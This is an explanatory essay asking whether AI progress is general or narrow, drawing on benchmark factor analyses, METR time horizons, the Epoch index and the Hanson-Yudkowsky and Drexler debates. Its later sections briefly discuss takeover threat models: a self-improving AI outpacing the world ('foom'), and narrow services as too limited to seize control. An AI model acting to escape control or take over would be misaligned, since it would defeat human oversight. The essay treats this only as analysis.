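Accuracy at one hospital also doesn't guarantee accuracy at the next. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC (the ranking measure from the retina experiments, on which guessing gives 50%) was 93.1% on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 81.5% on X-rays from a third.

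The network could score well on X-rays from its two training hospitals by recognising which hospital each came from. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every X-ray from the first hospital above every X-ray from the second would have an AUC of about 86%. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly from the images. At a third hospital, knowing where an X-ray came from doesn't help to identify which patients have pneumonia.

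This is one study, with an unusually large difference between the training hospitals, but smaller drops are common. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on data from outside the original source. Performance fell for 81% of them. It fell by at least 5 points for about half and by at least 10 for about a quarter.

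Similar failures occur outside imaging. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected sepsis. A more capable model trained on the same records could have made the same mistake, because the fault was in the data and the test.

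Narayanan and Kapoor see such cases as a reason to expect slow adoption in high-stakes work, because developers and regulators have to find these errors before anyone can rely on a system. Patel thinks people use slow adoption as an excuse for what models can't yet do. He argues that skilled immigrants fit into new companies quickly, and that an AI with human-like abilities would do so even faster.

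Radiology gives each of them some support. A drop in AUC from 93% to 82% reflects a missing ability, and a network that adjusted to a new hospital as well as a good radiologist does would be much easier to introduce. But the hospital couldn't know in advance that it had bought such a network, so it would still have to collect its own scans, have doctors establish the right answers, and compare the network's answers with them. It would have to repeat this when it replaced its scanners.

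## Do AI abilities improve together or one at a time?

AI abilities could improve together even if each new domain takes separate work. Researchers check whether they do by comparing the scores of many models on many tests.

### One factor behind many scores

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces this kind of comparison to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed that this was due to a single general ability, which he called g. Factor analysis measures how much of the variation in a table of scores can be explained by one such quantity or a few.

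Here are invented percentage scores for five models, released one a year.

| Model | Lip reading | Face recognition | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

The three correlations between tests are all 0.97 or 0.98, where 1 would mean that the scores on two tests rise exactly in step. Principal component analysis, a simple relative of factor analysis, first rescales the tests so that each has the same average and spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most, which is the first component. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, the first component's share of the variation is

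share = (1 + (k − 1) · r) / k.

With three tests and a correlation of 0.97, the share is 98%, so one number per model would reproduce nearly the whole table. If the three tests were unrelated, the share would still be 33%, because one component can always account for one test. A share of 60% is therefore less impressive with three tests than with twelve.

### What real scores look like

Early studies of language models found that one factor explained most of the variation in their test scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. Within each family of models, the score on the first component rose steadily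 with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests on people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The formula would give 75% for a correlation of 0.73, but their method included a second factor, for knowledge and reading, which accounted for some of what the tests had in common.

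The comparison with people probably exaggerates how unified the models' abilities are. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, one collection of exam questions, and none covered spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the scores reflect intelligence or just achievement, meaning knowledge and skills acquired in training.

Although others found a single factor, Burnell and colleagues needed three (comprehension, reasoning and language modelling) to describe the performance of 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The *ADELE technical blog* treats such conflicting results as a sign that the tests don't yet cover all the relevant abilities.

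*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a general factor, which accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten popular tests. The paper concludes that many of these tests measure much the same thing.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI analysed a more varied set of tests, including tests of computer use, games and video. The first component accounted for only about half of the variation in scores, though all the tests counted positively towards it. Many models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar cases, so the exact share depends partly on those estimates.

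The second component was only borderline distinguishable from chance, and Epoch AI doesn't report its share. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

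In a separate comparison of how tests rank models, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. A model's rank in programming therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test would. However, tests that cover models released over many years tend to correlate strongly, because a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything.

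Krakauer tried to remove the effect of newer models being better at everything. For 19 models with scores on five tests, he subtracted from each score the amount that the model's release date predicted. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The effect is evidently only part of the explanation, because models that were good for their date on one test were usually good for their date on the others.

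Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers specialise. On four tests, its share was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models released from September 2024. But the second group contained only four models, and they had little room to differ on the easier tests, where leading models were already near the maximum. When he added the models one by one in order of release, the factor's share across the growing set stayed above 90%.

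His other evidence of specialisation comes from subtracting the first component and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of the negative correlation, because it makes each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero across the five tests. A model that is above average on one test must then be below average on others. If the remainders vary about equally, their average correlation will be about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53.

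### One number per model

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) around this general factor. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, into one number for each model. The method, item response theory, comes from education, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. If C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is

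1 / (1 + exp(−a · (C − D))),

where a controls how quickly scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1. A model with an ECI of 140 would be expected to score 27%, one with 150 would score 50%, and one with 160 would score 73%. A program estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. It can connect an old benchmark to a new one if enough models have taken both.

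The index's scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each interval also depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150.

Rating models with a single number assumes that a model with a higher ECI should do better on every benchmark, apart from chance variation. LipNet and ArcFace would violate this assumption, because each would beat the other at its own task. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their domain, and it rates only models with at least four benchmark scores. The index therefore describes models built to do many things. The factor analyses are similarly limited, because they cover language models and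 leave out systems such as face recognisers.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but these can't show whether the two improve at the same rate, because Epoch AI rescales both to match its general index (*Domain-specific ECI*).

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on the general index, the ECI, has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. It rose from 137 for o1-mini to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

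### Uneven progress

The recent acceleration may be narrower than it appears from a general index. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. All three were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison.

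Time horizons allow a comparison across more domains. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h / t))).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how much harder longer tasks are. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a typical β of 0.6, a model would complete 65% of 30-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

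METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this method to existing test results.

| Domain | Time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |

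Horizons were growing in every domain in the table, and METR found no clear case of growth slowing. This supports general progress, but the levels and rates differed widely between domains. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, closing that gap would take about two years, which matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lagged. At the rate of Tesla's software, it would take more than nine years.

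METR's estimates are rough. It had no human timings for several tests, so it had to estimate how long the tasks took. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as for software tasks. The method didn't work for questions about videos, because questions about longer videos were hardly more difficult. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour.

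The horizons in the table are also out of date, since they come from models from 2025 or earlier. However, METR's more recent *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* repeats the main conclusion. It describes AI abilities as "jagged", and METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's own tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

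*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on a broader list of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
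| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved, by very different amounts, and three didn't improve at all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the weight given to each ability and the ways of adapting human tests to machines are matters of judgement. For example, doubling the weight on storing memories would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%. Changing the weights wouldn't make the scores for individual abilities any less uneven, but later models may have improved on some of the weak ones.

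Factor analysis can easily miss a gap like the one in long-term memory. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores can't correlate with those on other tests, so researchers have to leave the test out. They can therefore find a strong general factor even when every model lacks a particular ability.

### The same scores without any transfer

The invented scores at the start of this section could come from models in which no skill helps with any other. Suppose each "model" is a product containing three networks that share no weights. A network scores zero after training on 1,000 examples and gains 10 points each time its training data doubles. The following amounts of data would produce exactly the scores in that table.

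| Model | Lip-reading clips | Face photographs | Chess positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 64,000 |

The first component still accounts for 98% of the variation, although training one network can't affect the other two. The scores rise together because the company keeps buying more of all three kinds of data.

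Krakauer's adjustment for release date would remove the yearly trend, and without it none of this company's three correlations is positive. But suppose a rival releases products in the same years, trained on four times as much data for every skill. Its products would score 20 points higher on all three tests, and the adjustment would not remove that difference. The 77% that Krakauer found could therefore partly reflect differences in budgets between developers.

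A language model is a single network, but its abilities can also improve together because of the text it trains on. Web text covers mathematics, law, programming and much else, so a larger training run usually provides more practice at all of them. Ruan and colleagues' link between computing power and the first component fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that larger models acquire a general ability that helps with every task.

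Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single ability determines performance on all kinds of task, so developers improve everything by improving it. In the contingent world, each ability takes unrelated work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds.

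Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI acknowledges that this evidence is weak because the second component is barely distinguishable from noise. The five highest-scoring models on it also date from 2024 and 2025.

Krakauer describes two possibilities between these extremes, both from psychology. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests may correlate because each draws on many small abilities, some of which the tests share. Abilities may also help one another develop, which psychologists call mutualism. In both cases, training on one task could improve performance on another without a single general ability. The size of the first component can't show which of these explanations is correct.

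### Holding back a domain

A correlation across models doesn't prove that transfer happens within any of them. A more direct test would be to leave one domain out of training and measure whether performance in that domain improves anyway.

Suppose a model scores 30% in chemistry. Researchers train one copy on more of everything except chemistry, and its chemistry score rises to 40%. They train a second copy on the same material plus chemistry, and it reaches 55%. Transfer from other domains then accounts for 10 of the 25 points the second copy gained, or 40%. In the product made of three separate networks, training on more of everything except chess would not change the chess score.

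The controlled experiments trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects, but the models' pretraining data already included those subjects. A stricter experiment would remove a subject, such as chemistry, from the pretraining data. This is difficult because chemistry also appears in patents and in text about medicine and cooking. Researchers would have to decide how much of that material to remove, and their choice would affect how much transfer they measured. Large developers are best placed to run the experiment because they know what they trained on and can afford to train more than one version.

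Outsiders could try a cheaper test that Epoch AI proposes, which is to write a new benchmark for an unusual skill and check whether models' scores on it rise with the general factor. If developers had never trained for the skill, a strong correlation would be good evidence of transfer, but outsiders can't be sure that a skill is new to a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which leading models do badly get more attention, which could make abilities look less connected than they are.

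### Tests that are cheap to score

Most of the evidence comes from tasks that a computer can easily present and mark. METR notes that performance on such tasks is also easy to improve through reinforcement learning, and that researchers may choose to build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. Both factors would make progress look faster and more widespread than it is across the whole economy.

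METR gives the examples of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, whose main skills are mostly missing from benchmarks. A nurse has to notice a change in a patient's breathing and move the patient safely, and these skills are much harder to test automatically than a mathematics answer. Tesla's self-driving software, the only system in METR's comparison that works in the physical world, also improved most slowly, although one company's system is limited evidence.

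Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), this removed six of the 16 broad human abilities on an earlier list, including smell and touch. If those six had counted as much as the others and GPT-5 had scored zero on all of them, its total would have been 36% instead of 57%.

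## Does narrowness show that AI progress is not general?

Scores on different AI tests mostly rise together, but this would happen whether models were gaining one general ability or developers were paying to add many separate ones. People who disagree about which is happening therefore also cite other evidence, such as the history of software and how one program learned to play Go.

### A large stock of separate tools

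Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks ability consists mostly of many tools and pieces of knowledge, each useful for only some tasks. His main evidence is ordinary software. In *How Different AGI Software*, he argues that most of software's value comes from many small improvements rather than a few big ones. A small team can write an excellent Go program because the program does only one thing. Software with many uses, such as an operating system, takes much larger teams, and any single improvement makes less difference to it. A system that matched people at nearly every mental task in the economy would be broader still. Hanson compares its range of abilities to a nation's rather than a firm's, so he expects very many teams to contribute.

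From 2008, Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange about whether one AI system could improve itself so fast that it outpaced the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky called "FOOM". Yudkowsky thought that people outdo other animals because of their brain architecture, while Hanson gave more credit to the knowledge that people have accumulated and passed on. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scores their predictions, Hanson imagined leaving people with better-designed brains in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of what it had already built up.

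Language models fit Hanson's emphasis on knowledge, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But a language model learns law, cookery and programming in the same training run, with the same algorithm. So even if ability consists of many separate pieces, people may not have to build each one separately.

### Many narrow services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which many specialised AI systems each provide a service, such as translation or aircraft design, and call on one another. One of Drexler's examples of narrowness is that face-recognition networks are distinct from image classifiers, and both are distinct from networks that play Go. He would be surprised if one design turned out to be best for everything.

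Drexler thinks specialisation has lasting advantages. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time, and a company would gain little by merging the daily work. He expects the same of machine learning. In one translation system he cites, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, which came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning those roles.

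Drexler suggests matching tasks with services by using embeddings like those ArcFace uses for faces. Suppose someone submits a silent clip and asks for a transcript. If the request's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the lip reader's and 0.4 with the face recogniser's, the clip goes to the lip reader. If no existing service is close enough, another service trains a new one.

Because of that last step, Drexler's picture doesn't support the argument from narrowness. He separates learning from competence. A finished lip reader never has to learn anything new, as long as something else in the system can produce the next specialist. He concludes that a collection of services that could keep extending itself this way would be a general AI, even if its parts were relatively narrow. He therefore accepts something close to premise 1 but rejects the argument's conclusion.

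Drexler's critics doubt that the parts will stay narrow. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who expected collections of services to come first. But he thought a single system trained as a whole would eventually do better at most tasks, as had already happened in computer vision. Another critic argued that if many services need similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient.

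In 2023, Matthew Barnett wrote in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that Drexler had neglected foundation models. Drexler's CAIS report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Drexler maintains in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that systems made of many components have become dominant. The two claims are compatible, because the components may be copies of the same general model, specialised only by their instructions.

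### Steps towards what?

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that it is a fallacy to treat narrow successes as steps towards general intelligence. She notes that people greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and GPT-3 in similar terms. She cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

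The tree-climbing comparison suits Deep Blue well. Deep Blue relied on special chess hardware and on hand-written, hand-tuned rules for judging positions, little of which was useful for reading lips. The comparison suits AV-HuBERT less well, because pretraining on speech left a network that needed far fewer labels to identify speakers. Climbing a tree produces nothing a rocket engineer can reuse, but some narrow AI projects produce things other projects can use. Mitchell is right that a narrow success doesn't by itself show general progress, but it doesn't rule it out either. Settling a particular case requires checking what later projects reused.

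### One method in place of many

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a domain into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods based on search and learning overtake those programs as computing power gets cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

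Suppose a program with built-in knowledge scores 60 and gains 1 point each time its computing power doubles, while a general method scores 40 and gains 5. The general method catches up after five doublings. Until then, the program with built-in knowledge scores higher, and anyone comparing the two would reasonably prefer it.

Lip reading broadly fits Sutton's account, since learned features replaced hand-chosen measurements. But some problems still seem to need built-in structure. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which simulates particles and forces on a grid. Cranmer says ordinary deep learning is almost hopeless there but works when researchers build in the problem's symmetries, the changes that should leave the physics the same. Learning without built-in symmetries seems to take far more data and computing power. Sutton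 could reply that the general method will still win eventually, but that claim is hard to refute without a date by which it should happen.

His lesson is also about general methods, which can produce narrow models. LipNet and ArcFace both learned their features from data, yet LipNet cannot recognise faces and ArcFace cannot read lips.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero intensified this disagreement. Earlier versions of the Go program had learned partly from games between human experts and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network that learned only by playing against itself. It passed the best human players after three days and became stronger than every earlier version.

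Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence against Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, but DeepMind discarded all of it, and its program played better. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, accumulated knowledge of this kind should have been the main barrier to rapid progress, and no single laboratory should have been able to pull far ahead, because adapting AI to a new domain would require components from many companies. Yet in about two years, Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is unusually well suited to self-play.

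Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool in a long series. Computers already had superhuman ways to sort lists, and linear regression (fitting a straight line to data) already made better predictions than people in many fields. He expected researchers to find more such tools, but saw no reason to think this one was the last they would need, or close to it. Most software solves problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the hard part is managing the complexity. He thought the complexity of the broadest systems available would be better evidence.

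Language models have since become the broadest systems available, and they provide evidence for each side on a different point. Their basic design is simple given the range of work they do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of what it said also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a standard architecture and a lot of computing power to beat more specialised algorithms. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, those models depend on human knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on the data, more than for the architecture.

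The same essay says that DeepMind's StarCraft program and OpenAI's Dota 2 program both needed human data to get started, which would suggest that AlphaGo Zero was an exception. The StarCraft program did need human data, but OpenAI's program began with random weights and learned by playing against itself, although people designed many of its rewards.

Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 generalised more, with a simpler design, than even he had argued in the debate. The essay reports finding no clear prediction of this in the debate. Yudkowsky did predict that perhaps ten major insights, or even one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level. Hanson expected thousands of small insights and put more weight on computing power, and the essay judges that Hanson was closer on both counts. One commenter thought Yudkowsky was closer on how general AI architectures would be, and Hanson on the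 importance of computing power and large investments.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thinks that a list of what a system can do is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his formula simplifies to

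efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

- Skill is how well the system performs after learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system practised.
- Priors are what the system had at the start, including anything its developers built in for the task.
- Experience is the relevant information the system received while learning.

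Chollet then averages over a chosen set of tasks, which he calls the scope. Suppose two systems learn to name faces, a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both reach a skill of 0.8 with priors of 0.1. If the first needed experience of 0.9 and the second 0.1, their efficiencies are 0.4 and 2, so the second learned five times as efficiently even though both name faces equally well.

On this definition, great skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it with more data or more built-in knowledge. A trained network's narrowness is also weak evidence against it. Chollet distinguishes a program that has a skill from the system that produced the program, and a lip-reading network with fixed weights is such a program. Intelligence therefore depends on how much data and prior knowledge the training process needed to make that network, and how much it would need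 to make a face recogniser.

The formula is hard to apply. Its exact version depends on the length of the shortest program that could solve each task, which no algorithm can calculate in general. It is also hard to decide whether to count pretraining. A language model may learn a new task from two examples, which looks extremely efficient if its pretraining doesn't count and much less so if it does. A customer who wants a transcript also has little reason to care how efficiently the model learned to produce one.

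### Is human intelligence general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject generality as a goal. The group includes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. They argue that people are good at the tasks that mattered for survival and don't notice how much else they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary computers can easily beat him, so he is good only by human standards.

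Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

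Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the fraction, but it may not matter much. Their argument counts every possible problem, as do the no-free-lunch theorems they cite, and hardly anyone wants most of those problems solved. They also argue that a system that divided limited energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. That rules out a system that is good at everything, but not one that is good at most of the work people do for money.

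Goldfeder and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. AlphaFold made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because its designers concentrated on that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson that built-in knowledge matters less as computing power grows, but say that a protein-folding system will still benefit from being trained only on that task. They expect a system that also had to fold laundry to do worse than a specialist unless it developed specialised internal parts.

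This exception is a large concession, because if internal specialisation counts, a single model could do every job and still fit the theory. When Dobs and colleagues trained one network on both faces and objects, it developed largely separate parts for each and did about as well as two specialist networks. Specialists are still clearly better at face recognition, but OpenAI's general-purpose o3 overtook an earlier model that engineers had specialised for programming contests.

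Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to beat people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They note that this is close to Chollet's definition, but his also accounts for a system's priors, which speed alone leaves out. A network pretrained on millions of faces would learn to recognise a new person almost at once, but that would be little evidence of how well it would do on chest X-rays. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful.

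### Testing the argument step by step

Premise 1 of the argument from narrowness is that trained models do not carry over to new tasks. This is true of a lip reader used zero-shot, but its frozen features do carry over, as tests of AV-HuBERT showed. In language models, transfer depends on the task. Training on mathematics improved programming but barely helped with logic puzzles.

Premise 2, that each domain needs its own data and engineering, doesn't follow from premise 1. Even if no trained network helped with a second task, developers could reuse the training algorithm, the architecture and the software. They could also use an old model to label data for a new one, as Ma and colleagues did for lip reading. Premise 2 could also be true if premise 1 were false. A hospital should test an X-ray network on its own scans even if the network turns out to work there without changes.

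Premise 2 is partly right when taken by itself. Lip reading and face recognition need different data, but the work needed to add a domain can shrink, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe with their ladder of generality.

The conclusion that AI progress is not general requires the cost of each new domain to stay high as developers cover more domains. It isn't enough that each domain has some cost of its own. Suppose one company spends $100 million on every new domain, so ten domains cost $1 billion and a hundred cost $10 billion. At another company, the first domain also costs $100 million, but each later one costs 10% less than the one before. Its first ten domains cost about $651 million, and its total stays below $100 million / (1 − 0.9) = $1 billion, however many it adds. Both companies could be selling only narrow models, so testing whether their lip-reading models recognise faces wouldn't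 show which company had falling costs.

How widely a model can be used and how its developers built it are therefore separate questions, as these examples show.

| | Mostly one reusable method | Mostly separate work for each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow models | AlphaZero, trained separately for chess, Go and shogi | Deep Blue, with its hand-tuned chess rules |
| Broad models | a language model pretrained on web text | a language model trained on hundreds of copied websites and programs |

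The bottom row is a simplification, because companies may use both kinds of training on the same model. The lower right-hand cell shows why breadth alone is no better evidence that AI progress is general than a lip-reading model's narrowness is evidence that it isn't. A chatbot that can use hundreds of programs may have learned a general skill, or its developers may have paid for training on each program.

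The conclusion also conflates two claims, that successes in several domains are separate achievements and that they are not progress towards a general system. The first could be true and the second false if the separate systems can work together and produce new ones, as Drexler expects.

A better version of the argument would drop premise 1 and claim that the cost of a new domain isn't falling, or is falling too slowly to matter. Patel's example of the biologist's slides supports this version, at least for skills that only one laboratory needs. The figures for labelled data are evidence against it. This version would be much easier to test, since companies know what they spend on each domain, although they rarely publish it.

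### Forecasting one domain from another

The more surprising a success in one domain would have been if progress were piecemeal, the more it should change forecasts for other domains. Suppose someone gives equal odds to Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's, and thinks AlphaGo Zero had a 60% chance of appearing when it did if Yudkowsky was right. If it had only a 10% chance under Hanson's view, the probability of Yudkowsky's view should rise from 50% to 86%. If it had a 50% chance under Hanson's view, the probability should rise only to 55%. The two men's disagreement was more or less about how likely AlphaGo Zero was under Hanson's view, which Hanson said had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools.

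A forecast for a domain also depends on whether the domain meets the method's requirements. AlphaGo Zero's success was good evidence that the same method would work for chess, which also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing against itself. It was much weaker evidence about lip reading, where a program can't generate its training data that way.

Yudkowsky argued in the debate that some tasks reveal more about generality than others. A computer can beat people at chess in a specialised, inhuman way, but he doubted that one could match people at biological research without also being able to learn many other jobs. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can take over one important part of that research. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold can't decide which proteins are worth studying or plan the experiments.

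People also use progress in AI research to forecast progress in other domains. Many expect AI systems to surpass people at everything soon after they can do AI research by themselves. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating research and development would not be enough to produce such a system. The effort required for each new domain matters here too. The narrowness of today's models would hardly slow down an automated researcher that could produce a specialist for any field with little effort, but progress would take longer if each field still required its own experiments, patients or road miles.

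### Could one advance create a lasting lead?

Hanson's view implies that no single developer should get very far ahead, because differences between developers tend to average out over many small improvements. Suppose two companies each try 100 improvements, each worth 1 point and with an even chance of working. Both will score around 50, and the gap between them will usually be no more than about 14 points. If there is instead only one improvement to try, worth 100 points and with the same even chance of working, then half the time only one company will get it, and the gap will be 100 points.

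In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson says that three kinds of technology are each quite rare: those that bring a very large advance at once, those that improve abilities broadly, and powerful ones that a single project keeps secret for long. A technology of all three kinds should be rarer still. If each description fitted one technology in ten and they were unrelated, all three would fit one in a thousand. But they may well be related, since a method that works in many domains is also more likely to bring a large advance. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change Hanson's view of intelligence.

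Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was such a case. If nobody else could build it, he suggested, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise in using existing ideas, or both, and neither of those is a secret general method.

A general advance can also spread to many companies before it gives any one of them a lasting lead. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that most developers now use the same basic architecture, the transformer, so an improvement to it could help with speech, text and images at many companies. Yudkowsky had expected improvements to stay within the project that made them, because every project would have a different design. A company could still get ahead if it kept its improvements secret or had far more computing power.

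### Safety tests

Hanson reports that Drexler considers powerful AI safer when it is divided into services, because each service's task is too narrow for it to pose much risk of taking over the world. Narrowness should also make a system easier to test. A lip reader that can only output text needs to be tested on how well it transcribes, but not on whether it would carry out a cyberattack. Drexler adds that developers can release each version of a system as fixed software, so a test result stays valid until they change the software.

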